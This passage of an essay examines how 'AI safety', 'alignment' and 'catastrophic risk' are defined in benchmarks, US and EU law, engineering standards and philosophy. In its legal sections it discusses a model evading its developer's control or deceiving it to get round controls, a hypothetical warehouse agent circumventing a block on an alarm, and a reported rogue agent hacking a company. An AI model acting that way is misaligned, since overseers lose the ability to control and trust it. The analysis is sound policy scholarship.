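Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the first three safety tests were about as closely tied to capability as those tests were to one another. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could therefore truthfully report a higher "alignment" score for a model that was mainly larger, which would add to the false assurance that worries Krueger.

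Their best example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve its score by getting more answers right without becoming better calibrated. Someone who announced better calibration on that basis would get credit for calibration when the model had only become more accurate.

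A high correlation with capability doesn't rule out a gain in safety. If a larger model gives fewer false answers about medicines, patients are better off, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability can bring improvements like this, but point out that it also makes models more useful for building weapons. They want to define AI safety, within machine-learning research, as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capability.

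This is also a persuasive definition, because it reserves the approval and funding attached to "safety" for work that wouldn't happen anyway. That rule makes sense for a funder with limited money. It is much less useful to a hospital buying a chatbot, which needs to know whether the product will harm patients, not whether safety researchers deserve the credit.

### What later tests of the tests found

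Researchers have since found other ways for a safety score to mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though they could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

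The benchmarks also produced different safety rankings, so a company could choose whichever test its model happened to pass. Among 18 models tested on three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. It came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, labelling only 4 percent of them correctly. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusal from failure, so a weak model that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

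Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about correlations. Across seven models, two of the safety measures had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues used more than 18 models, but those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

The relation between safety and capability also varies in agents, and some safety work clearly does make them safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes safety and capability as only partially correlated and notes that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability more than general improvement would predict.

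A larger review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a model can pass a safety test without being safe. It examined 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks their designers already knew about. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. For 79 percent, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, so a rude reply could count as much as instructions for a poison. The names of measures can also mislead, since *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, describes some that use the same name for measures calculated in different ways.

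An experiment could test whether calling a model "safe" makes people approve of it more than the evidence supports. Researchers would tell some buyers that a model is safe, and tell others only that it refused 95 percent of a fixed list of harmful requests. If the first group were much more willing to let it handle their bank accounts, the word would be adding approval well beyond what the test result supports. The same design would work for "aligned", with the second group told, for example, that users preferred the model's answers. Outside the laboratory, one warning sign is that no product ever loses the label because the company changes the criteria whenever a model fails them.

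### Holding people to their words

A company that calls itself responsible also gives employees, customers and journalists a standard to hold it to, a benefit that critics of approving words tend to underrate. In 2018 Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Google was free to drop the list, and did so in February 2025, but the change was easy to see and criticise because the promise had been specific. If Google had promised only to be responsible, it could have changed its policy without changing the wording of its promise.

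Even partly insincere claims can do some good. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels slightly help the environment, whatever the hotel's motives. The European guidelines lost their red lines but kept some demanding advice, such as assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights before developing it. But the guidelines were voluntary, and by 2020 two ethicists from the expert group had complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

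AI companies' safety frameworks are a more promising kind of commitment. They set out in advance which dangerous abilities in a model would trigger extra protections. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had adopted one. Such a framework gives "safe" some criteria that a model could fail to meet. But many of the measures are voluntary, and developers have no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable, so each company largely sets its own standard for calling a model safe.

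Environmental advertising had the same weakness. Newer EU rules require companies' claims about their future environmental performance to be transparent and verifiable, according to the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency. The EU has since passed a law banning some forms of social scoring and face recognition, two practices on Metzinger's list, instead of redefining "trustworthy".

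## Definitions in laws and technical standards

Legislators can stipulate a new sense for a word, as an academic author can, and then fine companies that ignore it. The new sense may be far from ordinary usage. California's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, and in 2022 a state appeal court ruled that officials could therefore protect bumblebees under the endangered species law. California widened the word's meaning to protect more animals, whereas the biologists in Carnap's example narrowed it to state better generalisations. The legal definition did not require anyone to believe that bees are fish or to call them fish outside court.

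### How a legal definition binds people

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, opens its definitions with "For purposes of this chapter" (the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). New York's law and the EU AI Act open theirs in much the same way. These definitions bind companies with duties under each law, and the officials and judges who apply it, but only when they are dealing with that law. Researchers can therefore legally use "catastrophic risk" to mean only human extinction.

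People can still dispute what a defined term means, because its definition consists of other words, most of which are undefined. SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "critical safety incident" but not "safety" or "alignment". The law also refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer and to "loss of control" of a model, but defines neither phrase. Courts often presume that lawmakers who use two different phrases mean two different things, so a judge might have to decide how these differ. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary from the AI safety community, treats "evading the control" as "loss of control".

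Companies and regulators have to interpret a definition long before any judge does. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that a company uses heavily for its own work but never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are exempt.

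### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act, lists 68 definitions. None of them is of "safety" or "alignment" either. The broadest term for dangers from advanced models is "systemic risk", which has to meet three conditions:

1. The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
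3. It can spread at scale to the products and services that other companies build on the models.

"Safety" is one item in that list, separate from health and rights. A model that discriminated against millions of job applicants could therefore pose a systemic risk even if no one called discrimination a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini widened "AI safety" to cover both bias and catastrophe, whereas the EU's lawmakers covered both with the term "systemic risk" and avoided the dispute over the word "safety".

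A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Because this standard is hard to apply, the law adds a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is ten times higher, at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the European presumption but not California's definition.

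The European Commission has to change the computing threshold when technical progress requires it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that the Commission had prioritized a review of the threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the act dated 27 July 2026.

The act also defines a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to

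- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an incident serious. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, but it covered only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in certain products, and explicitly excluded general-purpose models. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, downtime and large drops in accuracy among its examples of an incident or malfunction. A drop in accuracy would be serious only if it led to one of the four results.

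Lawmakers have already redefined one of the EU AI Act's safety terms. An AI system that serves as a "safety component" of certain products counts as high-risk and has to meet stricter rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, acknowledges that the original definition was not clear enough for companies to tell which systems it covered. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and the system's provider determines that purpose. Software that only makes a machine faster or more convenient doesn't qualify.

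The amended act has a second test, under which any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. Without it, a company could avoid the definition by describing a safety system as a convenience.

Lawmakers completed the revision less than two years after the act came into force. No group of researchers has revised "alignment" nearly as quickly or conclusively. But the lawmakers only had to change what one text requires, without changing how people talk.

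### "Catastrophic risk" in three American states

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
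2. carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The term covers four kinds of event: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

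New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally used a different term, "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Three months later the state replaced the term with "catastrophic risk" and lowered the number of people to more than 50 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The wording now matches California's almost exactly, although developers have only 72 hours to report (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has since passed a law whose definition is "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois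 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The number 50 came from negotiation. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had set the threshold at more than 100 people. No fact about AI determines how many casualties make a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers can apply a number without first settling what a catastrophe is.

### "Safety" in technical standards

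Technical standards define "safety", which these laws leave undefined. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write standards, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". IEC 61508, the standard that Fearnley and Habli used as a baseline, defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Neither definition sets how much risk is acceptable, so engineers, regulators and customers have to decide that for each kind of product.

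Guide 51 also advises writers to avoid "safety" and "safe" as adjectives where they add no information, because readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk at all. It prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The guide evidently limits the use of "safe" because of the word's approving associations, whereas most people in AI have not chosen to use it less.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework takes its definition of "safe" from another ISO/IEC document. Under this definition, an AI system should not, under defined conditions, endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". The definition leaves out discrimination and privacy, which the framework covers under other headings. It also leaves out the idea of tolerable risk, so read literally it is stricter than Guide 51.

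These documents are voluntary by default, but a carmaker may write a standard into a supplier's contract, a government may refuse to buy equipment that doesn't meet it, or a law may refer to it. In the EU, a product that follows a "harmonised standard", one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The harmonised standards for AI are late, and the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason why complying with the AI Act had been harder than expected.

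SB 53 gives standards a much weaker role. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the law doesn't list any standard they have to meet.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The wording comes from the standards document Guide 51, with one small word added.

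### One accident under several definitions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run a chemical warehouse. The agent is built on a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so both European and Californian rules apply to the model's developer. The company tells the agent to cut the electricity bill. The agent switches off the ventilation fans at night and silences a gas alarm that it wrongly classifies as faulty. It has permission to do both. Gas escapes and catches fire, killing 8 people and seriously injuring 34. Property damage comes to $300 million, and the developer's shares lose $4 billion in value.

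If the warehouse is in Rotterdam, this is a serious incident on several grounds. The developer would have to send the Commission's AI Office "relevant information" about it without undue delay, under the duty quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

If the warehouse is in Oakland, the accident probably doesn't count. The 42 casualties are too few and the damage is too small, and California and New York both exclude losses in share value. Even with 54 casualties, the agent would not have done any of the three things on the list. It used powers that its operator had given it, so it didn't evade anyone's control, and an honest mistake is not murder or assault.

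If the developer had blocked the agent's access to the alarm and the agent had found a way around the block, that would look like loss of control. One injured person is enough to make loss of control a critical safety incident. If only 42 people were hurt, it is harder to say whether harm from a "catastrophic risk" has also occurred, because the definition concerns what could foreseeably have happened. A prosecutor could argue that the same gas might easily have reached 200 people.

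| What happened | "Serious incident" (EU) | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" (California, New York) | "Critical safety incident" (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 casualties, agent used its permissions | Yes | No | Probably not |
| 54 casualties, agent used its permissions | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| 42 casualties, agent got round a block | Yes | Arguable | Yes, if this is "loss of control" |
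| 54 casualties, agent got round a block | Yes | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable and material | Yes |
| Agent got round a block, nobody hurt, little damage | Probably not | No | Only if it deceived its developer and this showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased |

The accident can't be classified as directly under the standards, because they define safety by a system's risk rather than by one result. IEC 61508 has four levels of reliability for safety functions. An alarm that is rarely needed can meet the second lowest level if it fails fewer than 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. If a company's warehouses had 300 gas leaks a year, up to about three missed alarms a year could be consistent with that level. The warehouse might therefore have been "safe" in the engineering sense on the night of the fire. Investigators would want to know how often the agent makes this mistake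 and whether anybody assessed the risk before giving it control of the alarm.

Christiano would call the agent aligned in the first version of the story because it was trying to save electricity, as its operator wanted, but this does not change any of the legal answers.

The last row of the table matters most to many safety researchers, who want to learn from harmless escapes before a harmful one happens. New York's original bill would have covered more of these cases, through a category that the amended law drops. Its definition of "safety incident", as summarised in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

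A case from July 2026 shows what the change could mean. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. California's list of conduct includes cyberattacks without human oversight. But if such an attack injures nobody and costs, say, $20 million, it is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes, or if somebody can show that the loss resulted from a risk of far greater harm.

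### Who chose the words

Researchers had a good deal of influence on the Californian text, though mostly indirectly. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In its June 2025 report, the group warned of "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", a passage quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 53's opening findings list the same three dangers in the same order. These dangers also roughly match the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

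Campaigners and companies then worked on the details. The groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic and several AI safety groups supported it. Business groups opposed it or asked for changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what legislators changed "to address opposition concerns". They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. They also

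- exempted harmful information that is already publicly available in much the same form,
- exempted lawful activity by the federal government,
- raised the revenue at which a developer counts as "large" from $100 million to $500 million, and
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Near misses were dropped from California's definition because of bargaining, not because anyone had shown that they were unimportant. Lowering the threshold to 50 people, however, made the final definition broader.

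In Europe, researchers helped specify what "systemic risk" covers. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists loss of control as a systemic risk and describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also mentions misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause, but doesn't require developers to measure it. This is probably the closest that any text with legal effect has come to the vocabulary of alignment researchers.

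### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills on frontier AI, so no federal definition of these terms binds developers yet. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer but had not reached a vote of the full House. The most comprehensive was the FRONTIER Act, which could become the first national framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026) in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

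Other proposals are at an earlier stage. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) uses "AI safety" in its title, but an outline can use the phrase without specifying what it covers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell offered six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", a phrase that is compatible with both narrow and broad views of what AI safety should cover.

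Anthropic's draft federal bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*. Anthropic had earlier supported SB 53, which uses the same figures.

### Do legal senses spread?

Legal definitions have spread quickly from one law to another. New York gave up its own term for California's within six months of SB 53's signing, and Illinois copied the definition that summer. Legislators had a practical reason to share a definition, because a company that operates in three states would rather prepare one set of documents. They also had official wording to copy exactly, which people who pick up a word from conversation don't have.

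People outside the legislatures have been less exact. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* changes "more than 50" to "50 or more". It also lists help with weapons, unsupervised crime and evading control as alternatives to the threshold, but the law requires both the threshold and one of these three. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* describes catastrophic risk as a model that "demonstrates the ability" to kill or injure 50 people. Even the opening summary of the Assembly committee's analysis mentions 50 deaths and leaves out injuries.

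The errors in these brief summaries are small, but in each case the writer gave the numbers without the conditions attached to them. A reader would therefore expect the warehouse accident with 54 casualties to count.

Companies have borrowed less from legal definitions than one might expect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its own, far higher bar, defining "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This let the company use the legal sense where the law required it and its own terms elsewhere. As Thomasson observed, lawyers have long treated "person" in much the same way.

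The legal sense has a better chance of spreading through system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. SB 53 lets a developer put its required summary of catastrophic risks in a system card, so the employees who write the cards will have to use "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense at least once per model. They could easily use it that way in the rest of the card too. Comparing how system cards from before and after January 2026 use the term would show whether they have, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

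Academic papers have drawn more on standards than on statutes. Fearnley and Habli measured the drift of "safety" against the definition in IEC 61508, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued for their own definition without relying on any law. This is weak evidence about the influence of statutes, because SB 53 is so recent.

So far, legislators have mostly adopted terms that specialists already used. According to Wharton's *SB 53*, "catastrophic risk" was already the usual name for mass harm in AI governance circles. The main developers were also publishing "frontier AI frameworks" before any law required them, according to the California law's findings. California's legislators added numbers, exceptions and penalties. Deutsch would regard this as the easy kind of change, since it adds a technical sense without displacing an old one.

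### Whether definitions should bind

The main attraction of a binding definition is that a company required to report a "critical safety incident" can't avoid doing so by saying that it understands safety differently. New York's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can impose much larger fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 percent is €300 million.

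In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and many other groups signed a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking for mandatory standards set by the government rather than by companies. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". A statutory definition is only part of what they want. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, but each large developer chooses its own thresholds for when a model might pose such a risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its new powers began.

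Opponents of detailed rules worry that legislators will write a definition into law before anyone understands the technology. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Computing thresholds are the clearest example, because they measure how much arithmetic went into a model, and a better training method could produce an equally dangerous model with less. California's legislators foresaw this and told the state's technology department to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". They did not ask it to review "catastrophic risk". If the three kinds of conduct it covers turn out to be the wrong ones, the legislature will have to pass a new bill, despite any lobbying against it at the time.

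A binding definition also determines what companies can ignore. A framework that satisfies SB 53 doesn't have to mention accidents like the first one at the warehouse, where an agent makes a deadly mistake with powers it was allowed to use. Europe's broader definition would cover that accident, but only after somebody had died. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting a much lower threshold for reporting an incident than for treating a risk as catastrophic. Filing a report is a much smaller burden on a company than a ban or a large fine, and regulators would learn about escapes and near misses while they were still harmless.

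## Whether a new definition settles a dispute

Researchers who disagree about "alignment" can usually stop using the word and state their views in other words. If they then have nothing left to disagree about, their dispute was about the word, and agreeing on a definition will end it. If they still disagree, a definition may clarify the disagreement but won't settle it. A regulator deciding whether a fire was a "serious incident" can't avoid the phrase in this way, because the EU's AI Act attaches duties to it.

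### The man and the squirrel

The philosopher William James told a story about people arguing over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks quickly round a tree while the squirrel, on the trunk, keeps to the far side. James answered that the man does go round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people accept this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

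Chalmers uses this story in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) to introduce his definition of a verbal dispute. A dispute over a sentence is verbal if it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. One party may be wrong about the language. Suppose both people intend to use "go round" as everyone else does, and everyone else uses it only in the first sense. An externalist could say that they mean the same thing and that one of them has said something false. Chalmers would still call the dispute verbal, because the two people agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel.

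Likewise, if somebody proved that "alignment" had one correct meaning all along, researchers would learn something about their language but nothing about AI systems.

### Barring the word

People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so comparing definitions isn't always a good way to find out whether a dispute is verbal. Chalmers recommends a "method of elimination" instead:

1. Stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
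2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly about the word. If there isn't, it probably was.

Roughly, a disagreement is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original dispute the same way. In Chalmers's example, people who dispute whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute if they stop using the word "planet". They might still disagree about whether astronomers should use words in the way that most helps science, but Chalmers doesn't count this because it affects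 the argument about Pluto only through how people should use "planet".

The method has an exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", its speakers could not restate a moral disagreement without it, but the disagreement might still be real. He thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for very basic concepts. "Alignment" isn't that basic a concept, though "good", which appears in the broad definition of alignment, might be.

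When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests a version of the method that he calls the "subscript gambit". For example, one philosopher might say freedom is the ability to do what one wants, while another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using the plain word. They may then find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a clearer question than their original one. Or they may find that they disagree only about which of the two should be called "freedom".

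Yudkowsky had recommended much the same method in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If neither may say "sound", Albert says the tree causes acoustic vibrations, Barry says it causes no auditory experiences, and both are right.

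Yudkowsky also described how a shared word can hide disagreement. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would predict artificial intelligence within thirty years and congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using words like "computers" or "think", they might describe very different things. People probably agree just as easily that AI should be aligned, though one may be imagining a chatbot that follows its maker's rules and another a world in which AI has turned out well for everyone.

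Chalmers's subscripts are new terms, whereas Yudkowsky warns against replacing the old word with a new one. He wants people to describe what they would observe and how the thing in question works. This is useful even for people who like subscripts, since two researchers could both adopt "intent alignment" and still disagree about which systems have it.

### Arguing over a word for a reason

Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. What counts as "marriage" or "murder" in law can change people's lives. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture", but whether the public calls an act torture will still affect what people think of it.

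Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how people can argue about how to use a word without saying so. In their example, Oscar and Callie taste a chili they are cooking together, and Oscar says it's spicy while Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes but have different thresholds for "spicy", so both may be saying something true. They still have something to argue about, because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice. Each is arguing for a threshold that would lead to the chili they want.

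Plunkett and Sundell use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for a dispute in which each side uses a word in its own sense to argue that people should use it that way. One of their examples is a dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations, which counts inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to punish someone or obtain information as torture. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. Both speakers know what waterboarding involves, but laws and moral judgements depend on the word "torture", so the choice of definition affects what people may do to prisoners.

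The topic of such a dispute differs from the reason for having it. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a couple, Martha and George, who have to decide which car to buy and so argue about whether Subarus are good cars. Similarly, two people can argue about how to use the term "AI safety" because they want different projects to be funded.

Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (2017) that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. She is criticizing Sundell's account of disputes about beauty and taste, but the point is useful here. Two people who use "AI safety" in the same way can disagree about whether preventing extinction matters more than preventing discrimination. They could also agree on a use of the term for convenience without resolving that disagreement.

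Plunkett and Sundell's later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), adds that the speakers need not be sincere or be trying to persuade each other. Two people debating on sports radio whether a racehorse can be an athlete may care only about the listeners. Speakers may also judge a word by different standards, one moral and the other scientific, in which case they might not really disagree.

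### What Dai and Christiano disagreed about

Calling a debate merely verbal amounts to accusing its participants of arguing about nothing. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that this accusation carries a heavy burden of proof in philosophy, where people choose their words carefully. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano also chose their words carefully, and they did much of the work of eliminating the disputed terms themselves.

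Let alignment₁ be Christiano's narrow sense, in which a system is trying to do what its operator wants, and alignment₂ the broad sense that Dai defended, in which running the system leads to good outcomes. Without the plain word, their positions were roughly these:

| Claim | Dai | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| A system that is trying to help can still do harm by mistake | Agreed | Agreed |
| Such a system might corrupt its users' values | Agreed | Agreed that it might |
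| Researchers should treat that danger as urgent | Yes | Thought it much less urgent at first, then said the order of priority wasn't obvious |
| People may have true values that they are wrong about, and this makes the designers' task harder | Yes | Doubted that it would change which AI designs were adequate |

The main remaining disagreement is about urgency. Christiano estimated that work on the corruption of values was about ten times less cost-effective. He also sketched the kind of argument that could show he was wrong: human values might be so sensitive to new surroundings that changes within one generation could halve the value of the future. Researchers can look for evidence about that, but no definition of "alignment" will provide it. Dai said he and Christiano had discussed the question before without coming close to resolving it.

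The disagreement about true values affects the one about urgency. Dai argued that if people have true values, a future built around the wrong ones could be a terrible loss. If people have only preferences about how their values change, less is at stake, because whatever values they end up with are at least their own. The disagreement about true values may also be close to the limit of Chalmers's method, since it is hard to restate without words like "good" or "value".

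Dai also argued about urgency with Rohin Shah, and they hardly needed the word "alignment" in that argument. Shah thought that people whose AI systems were trying to help them could agree to hold back dangerous technologies while they took their time over difficult questions about values. Dai asked why the same reasoning didn't show that research on AI motives could wait, since people could agree to delay AI itself. Shah answered that AI development was already under way, whereas the rules for using advanced AI were still open. Dai then asked whether it would have been right to rely on such an agreement before AI development began.

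By Chalmers's test, the disagreement about urgency is not part of the dispute over the word. Christiano could have decided that the corruption of values was extremely urgent and still wanted a separate name for it, because he expected it to need different techniques. Even if Dai had decided that it could wait, he could still have said that the broad sense came first. Chalmers's test therefore gives much the same result as Sawyer's: the dispute over what "alignment" means was verbal, but the two men also disagreed about substance.

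Dai felt that using Christiano's sense of "alignment" meant "implicitly agreeing" with Christiano's priorities, even when everyone knew which sense was meant. Christiano conceded that definitions shouldn't set priorities, but still wanted to discuss the problems separately and compare their importance. Shah also supported separating a system's motives from its competence without implying that only the motives were urgent, but suspected it was too late to remove that implication.

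### What remains of the dispute over "AI safety"

Suppose that people who disagree about whether biased hiring software is an AI safety problem stop saying "safe" and "safety". They can agree that the software treats applicants unfairly and that someone should fix it. They may still disagree about

- how likely AI is to kill everyone,
- how to divide a limited amount of money between that danger and present harms,
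- whether publicity about one takes attention away from the other, and
- which experts governments should listen to.

None of these disagreements depends on whether the narrow sense of "AI safety", the broad one or the engineers' came first.

Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* calls for a sociotechnical approach to potential dangers as well as current ones. They could make the same proposal without the word "safety". Their proposal implies that governments need people who study institutions as well as people who study models, even for dangers that have not yet appeared. Someone who thinks the main difficulty is controlling a superintelligent system will want a different group of advisers.

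The name matters to both sides because it helps determine who gets invited. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries have more of this influence once journals, funding bodies and university departments have adopted them. Mike Solana made a hostile version of the same point when he told the reporter Albergotti that the people who gain from a broad definition are "very good at navigating bureaucracies". He was not speaking to the people he was criticising.

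The question about attention is the easiest to test. *Are AI Safety and AI Ethics Memetic Rivals* reports a student survey in which drawing attention to AI safety raised support for work on AI ethics. Students who were more concerned about one also tended to be more concerned about the other. This suggests that the two subjects don't compete much for public sympathy, at least among students, though they can still compete for grants.

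The disagreement about money is not properly part of the dispute over what counts as AI safety under Chalmers's test, because it affects that dispute only through the question of how to use the term. But the dispute is hardly *merely* verbal. If two funders promised equal and permanent budgets for preventing extinction and preventing discrimination, people would have much less reason to fight over the name, even without an agreed definition.

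### When a redefinition helps

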